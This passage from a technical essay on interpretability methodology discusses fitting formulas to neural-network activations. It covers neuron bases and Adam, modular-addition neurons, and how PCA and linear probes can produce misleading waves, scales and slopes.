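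That left Adam as the most likely cause. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's own gradient, so on the first step only the signs of the gradients matter. Suppose two weights have gradients 3 and 0.1. Ignoring the overall sign and step size, plain gradient descent moves them in the direction (3, 0.1) and Adam in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45°, the gradients become 2.19 and 2.05. Adam again moves by (1, 1), but in the original axes that step is (1.41, 0). The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the axes in which the network stores its weights.

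Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on children's stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam. It stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum, which has no preferred axes, although that run took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. These results are strong evidence that Adam is the cause, at least in small models.

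Even so, a single extreme coordinate is enough to produce a high kurtosis. A vector with 1,279 standard Gaussian entries and one entry of 20 has a kurtosis of about 74. The other coordinates may be as thoroughly mixed as after a random rotation, and the extreme one may not represent anything that a short formula could describe.

### One neuron in a modular-addition network

The best-understood neuron laws come from networks trained on modular addition, where two numbers are added and the result is the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on this task, using P = 113 and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

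"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" found that the network represents the inputs a and b as waves. The embedding supplies cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113. Attention and the MLP combine these into cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), and the output weights give each candidate answer c a score that contains cos w(a + b − c). This term is largest at the correct answer, but with a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 instead of 1. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves gives it a total of 0.008, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The trained network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

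Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron by a polynomial of degree two in the waves of a single frequency. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the formula has nine terms, that is, a constant, four waves and their four products:

z ≈ c₀ + c₁ cos wa + c₂ sin wa + c₃ cos wb + c₄ sin wb + c₅ cos wa cos wb + c₆ cos wa sin wb + c₇ sin wa cos wb + c₈ sin wa sin wb

Finding w is easy here because the inputs cover every pair. A two-dimensional Fourier transform of the neuron's 113 × 113 table of values shows which frequency dominates, and least squares gives the nine coefficients.

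For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the values of these neurons with their polynomials, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. The other 79 neurons kept their true values, so the test doesn't show how to describe them.

Why would a ReLU neuron follow a polynomial? Suppose its input is cos A + cos B, where A = wa + φ and B = wb + ψ, and φ and ψ are fixed phases. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. The first half contributes the separate waves of a and b. Expanding |cos A + cos B| in waves gives mainly a constant, cos(A + B) and cos(A − B), which are combinations of the four products. In this idealised case, the nine terms explain 96% of the neuron's variance:

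| Part of the neuron's value | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Separate waves of a and b | 74% |
| Wave of a + b | 11% |
| Wave of a − b | 11% |
| Waves at double the frequency and higher | 4% |

The network needs only the wave of a + b, which makes up about a ninth of the variance.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found a case in which the neuron formula is exact. His network has one hidden layer, no offsets, and an activation function that squares its input. He wrote down weights that solve the task, with which each neuron computes

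(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

This includes waves at double the frequency, which the nine-term formula lacks. The activation function therefore affects which candidate terms to list before fitting.

Gromov also found that gradient descent and AdamW reach approximately these weights. To measure how close each neuron was to having a single frequency, he took the Fourier transform of its incoming weights, scaled the coefficients so that their squares sum to 1, and added their fourth powers. The sum is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero and 1/D if D coefficients are nonzero and equal in size. The average over neurons rose during training but stopped below the value for the exact solution, so the trained neurons still contained some other frequencies.

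### Pooling neurons by frequency

A single neuron has a nine-term formula, but a weighted sum of neurons with the same frequency can have a formula with one term. Suppose that the phases φ and ψ vary independently and evenly across the neurons. If we weight each neuron by cos(φ + ψ) and take the average, the wave of a + b gives

average of cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) cos(φ + ψ) = ½ cos w(a + b)

Every other term in Gromov's formula averages to zero because its phase varies independently of the weight. His solution does this for all frequencies at once by setting the phase of each neuron's outgoing weights to φ + ψ.

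Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern in their transformer. The matrix from neurons to answer scores had almost no content outside ten directions, a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five frequencies. They read the neurons along each direction and fitted a single wave. For example, the cosine direction at k = 14 gave

44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb ≈ 44.1 cos w(a + b)

| What the formula describes | Formula | Variance explained |
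|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Nine terms at one frequency | Over 85% for 433 of 512 neurons |
| One pooled direction | A multiple of cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b) | 93.2% to 98.2% |
| All answer scores | A weighted sum of five waves cos w(a + b − c) | 95% |

The ten directions came from the output weights alone, so the activations along them did not have to follow these waves. Interventions also support the result. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

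In this network, the better basis depends on the kind of law. Neurons work well for input-to-activation laws, since most of them follow a known formula with one frequency, but they are poor variables for an activation-to-output law. In the idealised ReLU case, a straight-line fit to one neuron explains 11% of the variance of the wave required for the output, while the pooled directions provide that wave almost directly.

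The law keeps the same form across training runs, but its constants change. The networks from four other runs by Nanda and colleagues each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones. In the network of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each of the 512 neurons had a single frequency. Together they covered all 11 available frequencies, and the phases of neurons that shared a frequency were spread roughly evenly. The training method also matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts how many of the strongest input frequencies a network needs to reach 95% of its full test accuracy. The average was 6.7 with backpropagation and Adam, and 9.3 with another learning rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms altogether. A nine-term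 fit on one network is therefore a good first guess for another, but it still needs testing.

### Do neurons suffice in language models?

Barez and colleagues recount that researchers inspecting neurons by hand in earlier kinds of network found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Line length is a number, so a neuron that tracks it is a natural target for a formula. But picking out clear cases by hand doesn't show how common they are.

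*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched more systematically by training k-sparse probes, linear classifiers limited to at most k neurons, to predict whether a feature was present in the text. If k = 1 works nearly as well as a large k, one neuron carries most of the information. In middle layers, the paper found apparently dedicated neurons for some contextual features, such as the language of the text. In early layers, features more often required combinations of neurons that each also helped represent other features. Even when a probe with k = 1 succeeds, its neuron may also fire for other reasons.

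In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford University compared neurons with other bases by their effect on the output of Llama 3.1 8B. They used a benchmark of subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example. For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked neurons by estimated effect on 300 training pairs and tested the top k on 40 held-out pairs.

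The test replaces every neuron outside the chosen set with its average value. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains after this replacement, ideally 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the test replaces the chosen neurons instead, ideally 0.

When ranked by integrated gradients, a common ranking method, sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates with similar performance. Both come from the same MLP blocks, with neurons taken just before the last matrix and output coordinates just after it. This fits the argument for privileged axes well, although the comparison measures effects on the model's output, not how short a formula is.

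It still took somewhat fewer SAE latents than neurons to reach a given score. With a better ranking method, RelP, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect scores, which closed the gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations to estimate each neuron's effect, but the final test uses the original model.

In a second task, the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The automatic method returned 257 neurons for this question. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations in five of these groups changed the model's top answer, but scaling the "state" group did not. In most of the 50 questions, changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to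 the state. They plotted the answer probabilities against the factor by which they scaled that neuron, and one could fit an activation-to-output law to such a curve.

The 200 neurons for one grammatical distinction are a small fraction of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, but 200 variables are too many for most formula fitting and far more than a symbolic search can handle. The result also concerns causal importance, and a neuron can be necessary for choosing a verb without following any short law.

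The evidence that neurons mix unrelated things comes from a wider range of text. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes most neurons in ordinary networks as performing many distinct functions. This is compatible with the Transluce result because four sentence patterns vary only a few properties. A neuron that also responds to, say, chemical names would show no sign of mixing on any of them. A law fitted on such data may fail when the prompts change. Neurons tied to arithmetic in pretrained models, which a later section covers, raise the same concern.

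Training can make individual neurons better candidates for fitting laws. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. The parts of these models responsible for simple tasks often contained neurons, and even residual-stream coordinates, that matched natural concepts. But greater sparsity made the models less capable, and the result does not carry over to ordinary models.

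### Comparing neurons with rotated neurons

If neurons are special, random combinations of them should be harder to interpret. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this on an image-recognition network in *Network Dissection*. They compared the image regions where each unit responded strongly to regions that people had labelled with concepts such as objects, parts and textures, and counted the distinct concepts that had a matching unit. They then applied increasingly large random rotations to one layer's units. The number of matched concepts fell steadily, even though a rotation removes no information. The interpretable structure in that layer was therefore partly aligned with its neurons. The experiment compares neurons only with random directions, so another basis could still be easier to interpret than either.

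Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used random rotation as a baseline in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in models trained from different random starting points. They compared this correlation with the highest one found after randomly rotating the other models' neurons. Only a small minority of neurons had correlations clearly above this baseline.

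The baseline depends on the size of the model. Suppose the second model's activations vary equally in D independent directions and determine the first model's neuron exactly. The neuron's correlation with a random direction then has a standard deviation of 1/√D. With 4,000 random directions and D = 1,000, the best correlation is about 0.11. With 16,000 directions, it is about 0.06 if D also grows fourfold and about 0.13 if D stays the same. The same margin over the baseline can therefore mean different things in models of different sizes.

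Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, document a related problem with similarity scores between whole representations. They estimate the chance level by shuffling which inputs belong together, not by rotating neurons. When the score is the maximum over many pairs of layers, its chance level grows with the effective dimension of the activations. For the LLaMA-1 models, correcting for chance turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers, the trend with language-model size kept its sign after correction. They did not study universal neurons, but the universal-neuron score is also a maximum over many candidates, so comparing it across model sizes needs the same caution.

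### How failure shows

One symptom of a poor basis is that many neurons each explain a little of the output's variance. One can check for this by fitting the output with the best single neuron, then with the best two, and so on, and plotting the held-out R² against the number of neurons. If a linear law depends equally on d independent neurons, k of them explain k/d of the variance, so the curve rises in a straight line. In the modular-addition network, the solution was to pool neurons that share a frequency, which was possible because the frequencies were already known.

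Another symptom is a formula that holds only at high activation. If a concept present in 1% of inputs adds 4 to a neuron's value, and everything else adds standard Gaussian interference, then the concept is present in about 86% of inputs where the value exceeds 3, but only about 0.2% of those where it is between 1 and 2. To researchers who look at the strongest examples, the neuron appears to respond only to the concept, even though most of its nonzero values are unrelated to it.

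A fit restricted to large values can therefore look excellent without describing the neuron's behavior on most inputs. Selecting on the neuron's own value also biases the coefficients, as it does for any readout. Fitting over the neuron's whole range and reporting the error separately for low, middle and high activations is safer. If the error is small only in the top band, the formula describes when the neuron fires strongly but is not a law for its value.

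## Fitting on principal components

A law spread over many neurons can still be easy to see along a single direction. If each of 100 neurons carries the same signal s, with variance 1, plus its own independent noise with variance 9, then one neuron explains 10% of the variance of s. Along the unit vector that weights all 100 neurons equally, the signal has variance 100 and the noise still has variance 9, so the projection onto it explains 92%. This is also the direction of greatest variance, so principal component analysis (PCA) finds it without any information about s.

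Barez and colleagues mention that Elman used PCA this way in 1991 to trace the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. PCA selects directions only by their variance, which causes most of its errors.

### From prompts to a formula

The choice of inputs comes first, because the order of the principal components depends on the inputs as well as the network. Suppose that, for each input number n, one direction in a layer carries 0.1n and another, at right angles to it, carries 2 cos(2πn/10). Over the numbers 0 to 9, the wave has variance 2 and the linear part only 0.08, so the first component is almost exactly the wave. Over 0 to 99, the wave still has variance 2, but the linear part has variance 8.3 and comes first.

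Prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the law, such as wording. If wording changes the activations more than the number does, the first components reflect differences in wording. The usual remedy is to put each number into several templates and average the activation vectors for that number. When every number appears in every template, any effect of the template that doesn't depend on the number becomes a constant, which centring removes. If each number instead gets its own random templates, averaging over 20 of them only divides the variance due to wording by 20.

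Averaging over templates can also hide a law that holds within each one. If the same wave has a different phase in each template, the average wave is smaller than each individual wave, and it vanishes if the phases are evenly spread. The fit is therefore worth repeating within single templates.

Centring subtracts the mean μ from the activations. Without it, the first component tends to point from zero towards the mean, which is useless for a law about differences between inputs. But centring can lengthen a formula. If an output is x₁x₂ and the two variables have means 3 and 5, the formula in centred coordinates is (u₁ + 3)(u₂ + 5), which has seven nodes instead of three. To avoid this, one can find the directions p_k with centred data, then fit the law to the uncentred readings p_k·h.

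Scaling matters most when a few coordinates are very large. Suppose 1,279 coordinates vary independently with variance 1, and one more varies independently with a standard deviation of 20. That coordinate has 24% of the total variance and is the first component. If a law holds along some other direction with variance 9, that direction is the second component. It would be component 21 if 20 of the outlier coordinates that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found in a typical layer varied independently on this scale. Coordinates that are large but constant don't affect the components, because centring removes them.

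A few unusual tokens can also determine the first principal component. For example, a coordinate that is 1,000 on one token in a thousand and zero otherwise has a variance of about 999.

One can drop such coordinates or tokens before the analysis, or divide every coordinate by its standard deviation. But dividing makes PCA depend on the network's axes, and it gives coordinates that hardly vary, and may contain only noise, as much weight as the rest. Whitening, which rescales the components after PCA, keeps their directions and changes only the constants in the fitted formula.

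How many components should one keep? A course chapter by SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, lists three rules:

- Parallel analysis keeps components with more variance than their counterparts in random data.
- The broken-stick rule compares their shares with the average pieces of a randomly broken stick.
- Cross-validated reconstruction keeps as many as help to rebuild held-out data.

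All three are about rebuilding the activations, not about the law. For an input-to-activation law, the number of components matters little, since each component gets its own formula and adding one leaves the earlier ones unchanged. For an activation-to-output law, the components are the formula's variables, and the output error on held-out inputs is a better guide to how many to keep. In both cases, the mean and the directions should come from the training inputs only.

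### Replacing MLP blocks in a language model

Tan and colleagues followed most of this procedure when they replaced MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with formulas, hoping to make the model faster. Each block reads and writes 1,536 numbers per token. They fitted the principal components on about 178,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, with centring but no whitening, and reduced each block's input to 32 components and its output to 8. They then ran PySR on 6,000 samples to search for a formula for each output component.

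They measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.79 on the test text. There were two controls. One skipped the block entirely. The other compressed the block's input and output to the same components but ran the original MLP in between, which isolates the cost of the reduction. They ranked all 28 blocks by how little each replacement hurt, then replaced them in that order:

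| Blocks replaced | Rise with formulas | Rise with reduction only | Rise with blocks skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from the reduction to components, not from the formulas. The single-block results support this, since in 24 of the 28 blocks the formulas raised perplexity by an amount within 0.07 of the increase from the reduction alone. The clear exception is block 1, where the reduction raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982. One possible explanation is that the search, which was allowed to use 1/x, produced a formula that becomes enormous on inputs missing from the 6,000 samples.

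The formulas are less impressive when compared with skipping the block. For the first block replaced, they did 79% as much damage as skipping it, and the reduction alone did 80%. Even that small advantage over skipping may come from the block's average output rather than the formulas. Rebuilding an output from centred components adds this average back, while skipping omits it, and no control replaced a block with its average alone. The experiment is good evidence that these components were a poor choice of variables, but weak evidence that eight short formulas describe what a block does.

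When more blocks were replaced, the formulas did much better than the original MLPs on reduced inputs, so the drops in performance from reduction and formula-fitting do not simply add up. Perhaps a short formula is less sensitive than the full MLP to input distortions from earlier replacements.

### High variance does not mean relevance

Choosing variables by PCA is risky because the directions with the most variance need not be the ones that later layers use most. For example, let h = (10a, b), where a and b are independent with variance 1, and let the output be b. The first principal component accounts for 99% of the variance of h but explains none of the output.

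The Qwen experiment doesn't prove that this happened there, because 32 of 1,536 components may leave out a lot of variance as well as relevant directions. A preliminary test by Tan and colleagues gives clearer evidence that keeping more variance doesn't always help. They fixed the number of input components and increased the number of output components, which always keeps more of the variance. Perplexity first fell and then rose. They suggest that the additional components brought back poorly conditioned directions that disturb later layers.

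*Noninvasive Temperature Measurements in Tissue-Simulating Phantoms Using a Solid-State Near-Infrared Sensor* applied PCA to 700 infrared spectra of seven artificial tissue samples at five temperatures. The first five components accounted for 99.87% of the variance. The first barely changed with temperature, while the second to fifth all correlated with it. Keeping only the first component would have lost most of the information about temperature.

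It is therefore better to fit every component that can be estimated reliably and to rank them by held-out error instead of variance. This requires a correction for the number of components tried, since the best of 100 fits will look good by chance. Training a projection on labels, covered in the next section, avoids the ranking by optimizing for the relevant direction from the start.

### Components with equal variance

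Even a component that does carry the law may not have a unique direction. Suppose that the activations have the same variance λ along two components p₁ and p₂. Principal components are uncorrelated, so the variance along the rotated direction cos θ p₁ + sin θ p₂ is

λcos²θ + λsin²θ = λ

for every angle θ. Every pair of perpendicular directions in that plane is then an equally valid pair of components. If a layer carries n and sin n along perpendicular directions, uncorrelated and scaled to equal variance, PCA may return them separately or return their sum and difference.

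Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause the same trouble. For N independent Gaussian samples and true variances λ₁ and λ₂, the estimated axes are off by a typical angle of

√(λ₁λ₂/N)/(λ₁ − λ₂) radians

If two principal components have variances of 1.1 and 1.0, the standard error in their estimated directions is about 6° with 10,000 samples. With 100 samples it is about 60°, so the data hardly determine the axes. Adding a few prompts can then change the fitted formulas completely, although the plane containing the two components stays nearly the same.

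Circles always produce such a tie. Suppose that a layer represents a number by its position on a circle of radius r:

h(n) = μ + r cos(wn + φ)a + r sin(wn + φ)b

where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. If the inputs cover whole periods evenly, with at least three inputs per period, both directions have variance r²/2. PCA may return any rotation of them, so the two components are

r cos(wn + α) and ±r sin(wn + α)

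with an arbitrary phase α and an arbitrary sign. A fit such as 1.2 cos wn + 1.6 sin wn therefore contains less information than it seems to. Another run could equally have returned 2 cos wn. Only the radius, here √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2, and the period 2π/w belong to the network.

Neuroscientists analyze rings in the same way. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* projected a brain region's activity onto its first two principal components and defined the phase as each point's angle from the first component's axis. The speed at which the phase advances is meaningful, but its zero point is arbitrary because it depends on where the first axis falls.

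When the inputs are whole numbers, the period is also ambiguous. For example, cos(2π·3n/10) and cos(2π·7n/10) are equal at every whole number n, so periods of 10/3 and 10/7 fit equally well. The usual convention is to report the longer period.

If the inputs don't cover whole periods, the tie disappears and the first component's phase is well defined, but it still isn't meaningful because the range of the prompts determines it. Over half a circle, for example, the first component has 84% of the variance and runs parallel to the line between the two ends of the arc.

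Several circles of equal radius are harder to separate, because PCA can mix waves of different periods in one component. It is safer to fit cos wn and sin wn to all the retained components together and add up the variance explained, because rotating those components among themselves cannot change the total. The same caution applies to the language-model helix examined in a later section, which combines several circles.

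### Sinusoids without any oscillation

The waves described so far were present in the data, but PCA can also produce waves from data that contain none, as long as neighbouring inputs have similar activations.

Suppose the activation vector for each number equals the vector for the previous number plus an independent random step. This random walk has no repeating pattern. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives what PCA returns when there are many inputs and far more dimensions than inputs. In that case, independent steps are nearly perpendicular. If the steps have an average squared length of 1, the dot product of the positions after s and t steps is close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t.

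The inverse of the matrix of these dot products has 2 along the diagonal and −1 beside it, apart from one corner. It therefore compares each position with its two neighbours, and waves keep their shape under that operation because

2 cos qt − cos q(t + 1) − cos q(t − 1) = 2(1 − cos q) cos qt

For n inputs, component k comes out as a cosine, cos(πkt/n). Its variance is proportional to 1/(1 − cos(πk/n)), or roughly to 1/k², and the components' shares of the total variance are

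share_k = 6/(π²k²)

For a walk over 100 consecutive numbers, this gives:

| Component | Share of variance | Period of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 200 |
| 2 | 15% | 100 |
| 3 | 7% | 67 |
| 4 | 4% | 50 |
| 20 | 0.15% | 10 |

In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the gap between the predicted cosines and the actual components was mostly thinner than the plotted lines. An R² close to 1 for a cosine is therefore no evidence of an oscillation. The components even obey a law among themselves. If the first is A cos x, the second is ½A cos 2x, up to sign, and so

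PC₂ = PC₁²/A − A/2

A symbolic search would find this parabola easily, although the steps that produced it were random.

A steady drift adds a straight line to a random walk. The first component then follows the drift, and the remaining ones behave like those of a walk without drift. Over 1,000 steps, even a drift per step of a tenth of the typical step length accounts for about 83% of the total variance. A fit to such data would return a linear term and several waves, but only the linear term would describe anything systematic.

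Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found this pattern in real training runs. They recorded the 25 million weights of an image-recognition network, ResNet-50-v2, during training and randomly projected them to 30,000 dimensions. Apart from a larger first component, the variances matched those of a random walk, and the plotted paths looked almost the same. They also showed that when a force pulls the walk back towards a centre, the few directions where it pulls most weakly eventually dominate the components.

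A random walk is only one example of smooth data. Suppose that the inputs lie on a ring, like the remainders in modular addition, and that the similarity C of two activation vectors depends only on the distance between their inputs. Applying the matrix of similarities to a wave gives

Σ_m C(n − m)e^{iwm} = e^{iwn} Σ_k C(k)e^{−iwk}

which is the same wave times a constant. The components are therefore waves whatever the function C, and a cosine and a sine of the same frequency have equal variance. Plotted against each other, they form a circle. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, establishes the same connection between components and Fourier waves for physical systems on a regular lattice. A circle in the first two components may thus mean only that the layer places neighbouring inputs close together.

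Small shifts between neurons have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that share one bell-shaped response z(t) but respond at slightly different times. For a small shift τ_i, neuron i's response is

a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

so a component shaped like the derivative z′ appears beside the original response, and the next term of the expansion adds one shaped like z″. The derivative of a bell curve goes up and then down, much like one cycle of a wave. The same would happen in a layer whose neurons respond most strongly to slightly different numbers.

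These waves have misled researchers in other fields. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped the principal components of human gene frequencies across continents and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. Thirty years later, Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed that PCA generally produces such patterns when applied to spatial data, so they need not reflect any particular migration.

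In neuroscience, Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that the method can produce oscillations that are absent from the data when signals are smooth or shifted in time. Dyer and Kording's commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), adds that very different datasets can have similar principal components. Finding the same waves in a second network is therefore weak support for a law, because smoothness alone would produce them in both.

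### Surrogate data with matched smoothness

The table of periods suggests an easy first test, which is to change the range of inputs. Doubling the range from 100 numbers to 200 doubles the periods of waves that come from smoothness, while a wave tied to the last digit keeps its period of 10. A wave of period 10 would also be unexpected among the first few components of a random walk, where it would be component 20 for 100 numbers. A wave of period 100 over the numbers 0 to 99 is much less convincing, since smoothness alone would produce one in the second component.

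Holding out randomly chosen numbers is a poor test, because on smooth data a curve fitted to 36 and 38 predicts 37 well even if the formula is meaningless. Holding out a whole stretch at the end of the range is more demanding, because a false cosine keeps oscillating there and diverges from the activations.

The most direct remedy is to run the same fit on surrogate data, which are random activations with the same smoothness as the real ones but no law:

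1. Average and centre the real activations, then measure how the similarity of two vectors falls with the distance between their numbers.
2. Fit a smoothly falling curve to these similarities, such as an exponential decay.
3. Draw random vectors whose similarities follow that curve, with the same number of inputs and the same spread of variance across directions. If the real data drift, add the same drift.
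4. Repeat the whole analysis on, say, 1,000 such datasets, including the choice of components and of frequency.
5. Count how many of them give a fit at least as good as the real one.

If 300 of the 1,000 random datasets fit as well as the real data, the fit is no evidence of a law beyond smoothness. Each dataset needs its own frequency search, because searching over many frequencies improves the fit on random data too.

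Two common shortcuts give the wrong comparison. Shuffling which number goes with which activation vector destroys the smoothness, so nearly any smooth component will score higher than the shuffled data. Randomising the phases of the data's Fourier waves keeps the strength of every wave, including a real one of period 10, so the surrogates would contain the oscillation being tested. The falling curve in step 2 avoids this because it leaves out any bump in similarity at distances of 10, 20 and 30.

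## Fitting on linear probes and other supervised directions

Training a probe on labels can recover a direction that PCA misses. In the earlier example h = (10a, b), a linear probe trained on the output b puts all its weight on the second coordinate. But the result also depends on the labels, so a neat law in a probe's readout may come from the labels rather than the network.

### Training the probe and fitting the law

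Suppose each input is a prompt containing a number from 10 to 99. It is best to split the prompts by number, so that every prompt containing 37 goes in the same part. One part trains the probe, another supplies the readouts for fitting the law, and a third tests both. The test part should include a block of consecutive numbers, such as 80 to 99.

The split matters because a layer often has more coordinates than there are distinct labels, so some direction reproduces the training labels exactly, whatever they are. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) trained a probe on 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 coordinates, and its R² was 1.0 at every layer. Cacioli points out that a perfect fit like this cannot help to choose a layer. A law fitted to the probe's outputs for those 26 numbers would only describe the labels.

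Ridge regression is the usual way to train the probe. With N centred inputs and penalty strength λ, it multiplies the least-squares weight along a principal component of variance v by

Nv/(Nv + λ)

If N and λ are both 100, a component with variance 10 keeps 91% of its weight and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. Ridge therefore favours high-variance directions, though less abruptly than keeping only the first few components. λ can be set by cross-validation within the data reserved for the probe.

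### Probes for x, log x and x² can all succeed

A researcher who trains a probe to output x and then plots the readout against x will usually see a straight line. This is circular, because training fits the readout to x. If the label had been log x, a probe on the same layer might have produced an equally good logarithmic law.

The activations allow this whenever they trace a sufficiently curved path as x changes. Take ten neurons that respond most strongly to 10, 20, … and 100. Each has the value 1 at its preferred number and falls in a straight line to 0 at its neighbours' preferred numbers. At x = 34, the neuron for 30 has the value 0.6, the neuron for 40 has 0.4, and the rest are silent. To read out any function f, give each neuron the value of f at its preferred number as its weight. The readout at 34 is then 0.6f(30) + 0.4f(40):

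| Label | Readout at 34 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| x | 34 | 34 |
| x² | 1,180 | 1,156 |
| ln x | 3.516 | 3.526 |

All three probes have an R² above 0.999 for numbers from 10 to 100. They also work on numbers missing from the training data, as long as these lie between the training numbers. No single scale is built into the layer, so each probe's scale comes from the label the researcher chose.

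Holding out the end of the range exposes the problem. If training covers only 10 to 70, the neurons for 80, 90 and 100 never activate during training, so ridge regression gives them zero weight. From 80 upwards, all three readouts predict a constant.

The same test can distinguish two scales when a single direction carries the quantity. Suppose the activations encode log x along this direction only. A probe for x trained on values from 10 to 70 still reaches an R² of 0.95, because log x is nearly linear over that range. At x = 100, that probe predicts 74, while a probe for log x is still correct.

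Circularity is less of a problem in activation-to-output laws. If the variable is the readout of a probe for x, and the probe was not trained on the model's output, a formula that predicts the output from the readout is a real finding. The choice of label still affects the formula's length. An output equal to log r, where r is one probe's readout, may simply equal the readout of a probe trained on a different label.

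### A readout's slope equals its R²

Even when the label has the right scale, the readout of an imperfect probe looks compressed. Let ŷ be the least-squares readout for a label y. On the training data, the error y − ŷ is uncorrelated with ŷ, because otherwise a change of weights would reduce it. The covariance of ŷ and y therefore equals the variance of ŷ, and the slope of ŷ plotted against y is

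slope = Cov(ŷ, y)/Var(y) = Var(ŷ)/Var(y) = R²

On new data from the same range, this holds approximately if the probe has not overfitted. Ridge regression usually lowers the slope further.

If a probe has R² = 0.8 on labels x spread evenly from 0 to 100, and its average readout is linear in x, that average is 10 at x = 0 and 90 at x = 100. The probe therefore overestimates small labels and underestimates large ones. On logarithmic axes this resembles a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, because the average readout rises only fivefold, from 18 to 90, as x rises tenfold from 10 to 100. The layer may nevertheless carry x itself plus noise, without compression.

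Interference attenuates the slope, and this attenuation is built into the probe's weights. It can also create false trends across layers. If the noise shrinks from one layer to the next, R² and the slope both rise, which looks as if the network were gradually straightening its number line.

Dividing the readout's deviations from its mean by the slope measured on separate data removes the shrinkage. Models that predict people's ages from brain scans need a similar correction, and *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* builds one into the regression. Changing the strength of its constraint rescaled the map of age-related brain signals without changing its shape. Rescaling cannot change the form of a fitted law either, so any curvature that remains needs another explanation.

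### Number spacing under PCA and partial least squares

These problems affect work by several groups on whether language models space numbers evenly or logarithmically. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) compared an unsupervised projection, PCA, with a supervised one, partial least squares (PLS). They sampled numbers in groups around successive powers of ten, gave the models prompts such as "5=5, 90=90, 12=12, 1003=", and recorded the activation vector at the last equals sign. They then used each method to project the vectors onto one direction. The first PLS component is the unit direction whose readout has the largest covariance with the label, here the number itself.

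AlQuabeh and colleagues measured spacing by fitting αβⁱ to the gaps between the average positions of successive groups, where i counts powers of ten. If the gaps are all equal, β is 1 and the spacing is logarithmic. If the numbers are evenly spaced, each gap is ten times the last and β is 10. For positions that follow a power law xᵖ, β is 10ᵖ, so p = log₁₀β. A negative p means the positions are more compressed than in logarithmic spacing.

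| Model | β with PCA | Exponent | β with PLS | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | −0.08 | 2.62 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | −0.27 | 4.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | −0.24 | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 0.02 | 14.87 | 1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 0.12 | 1.93 | 0.29 |

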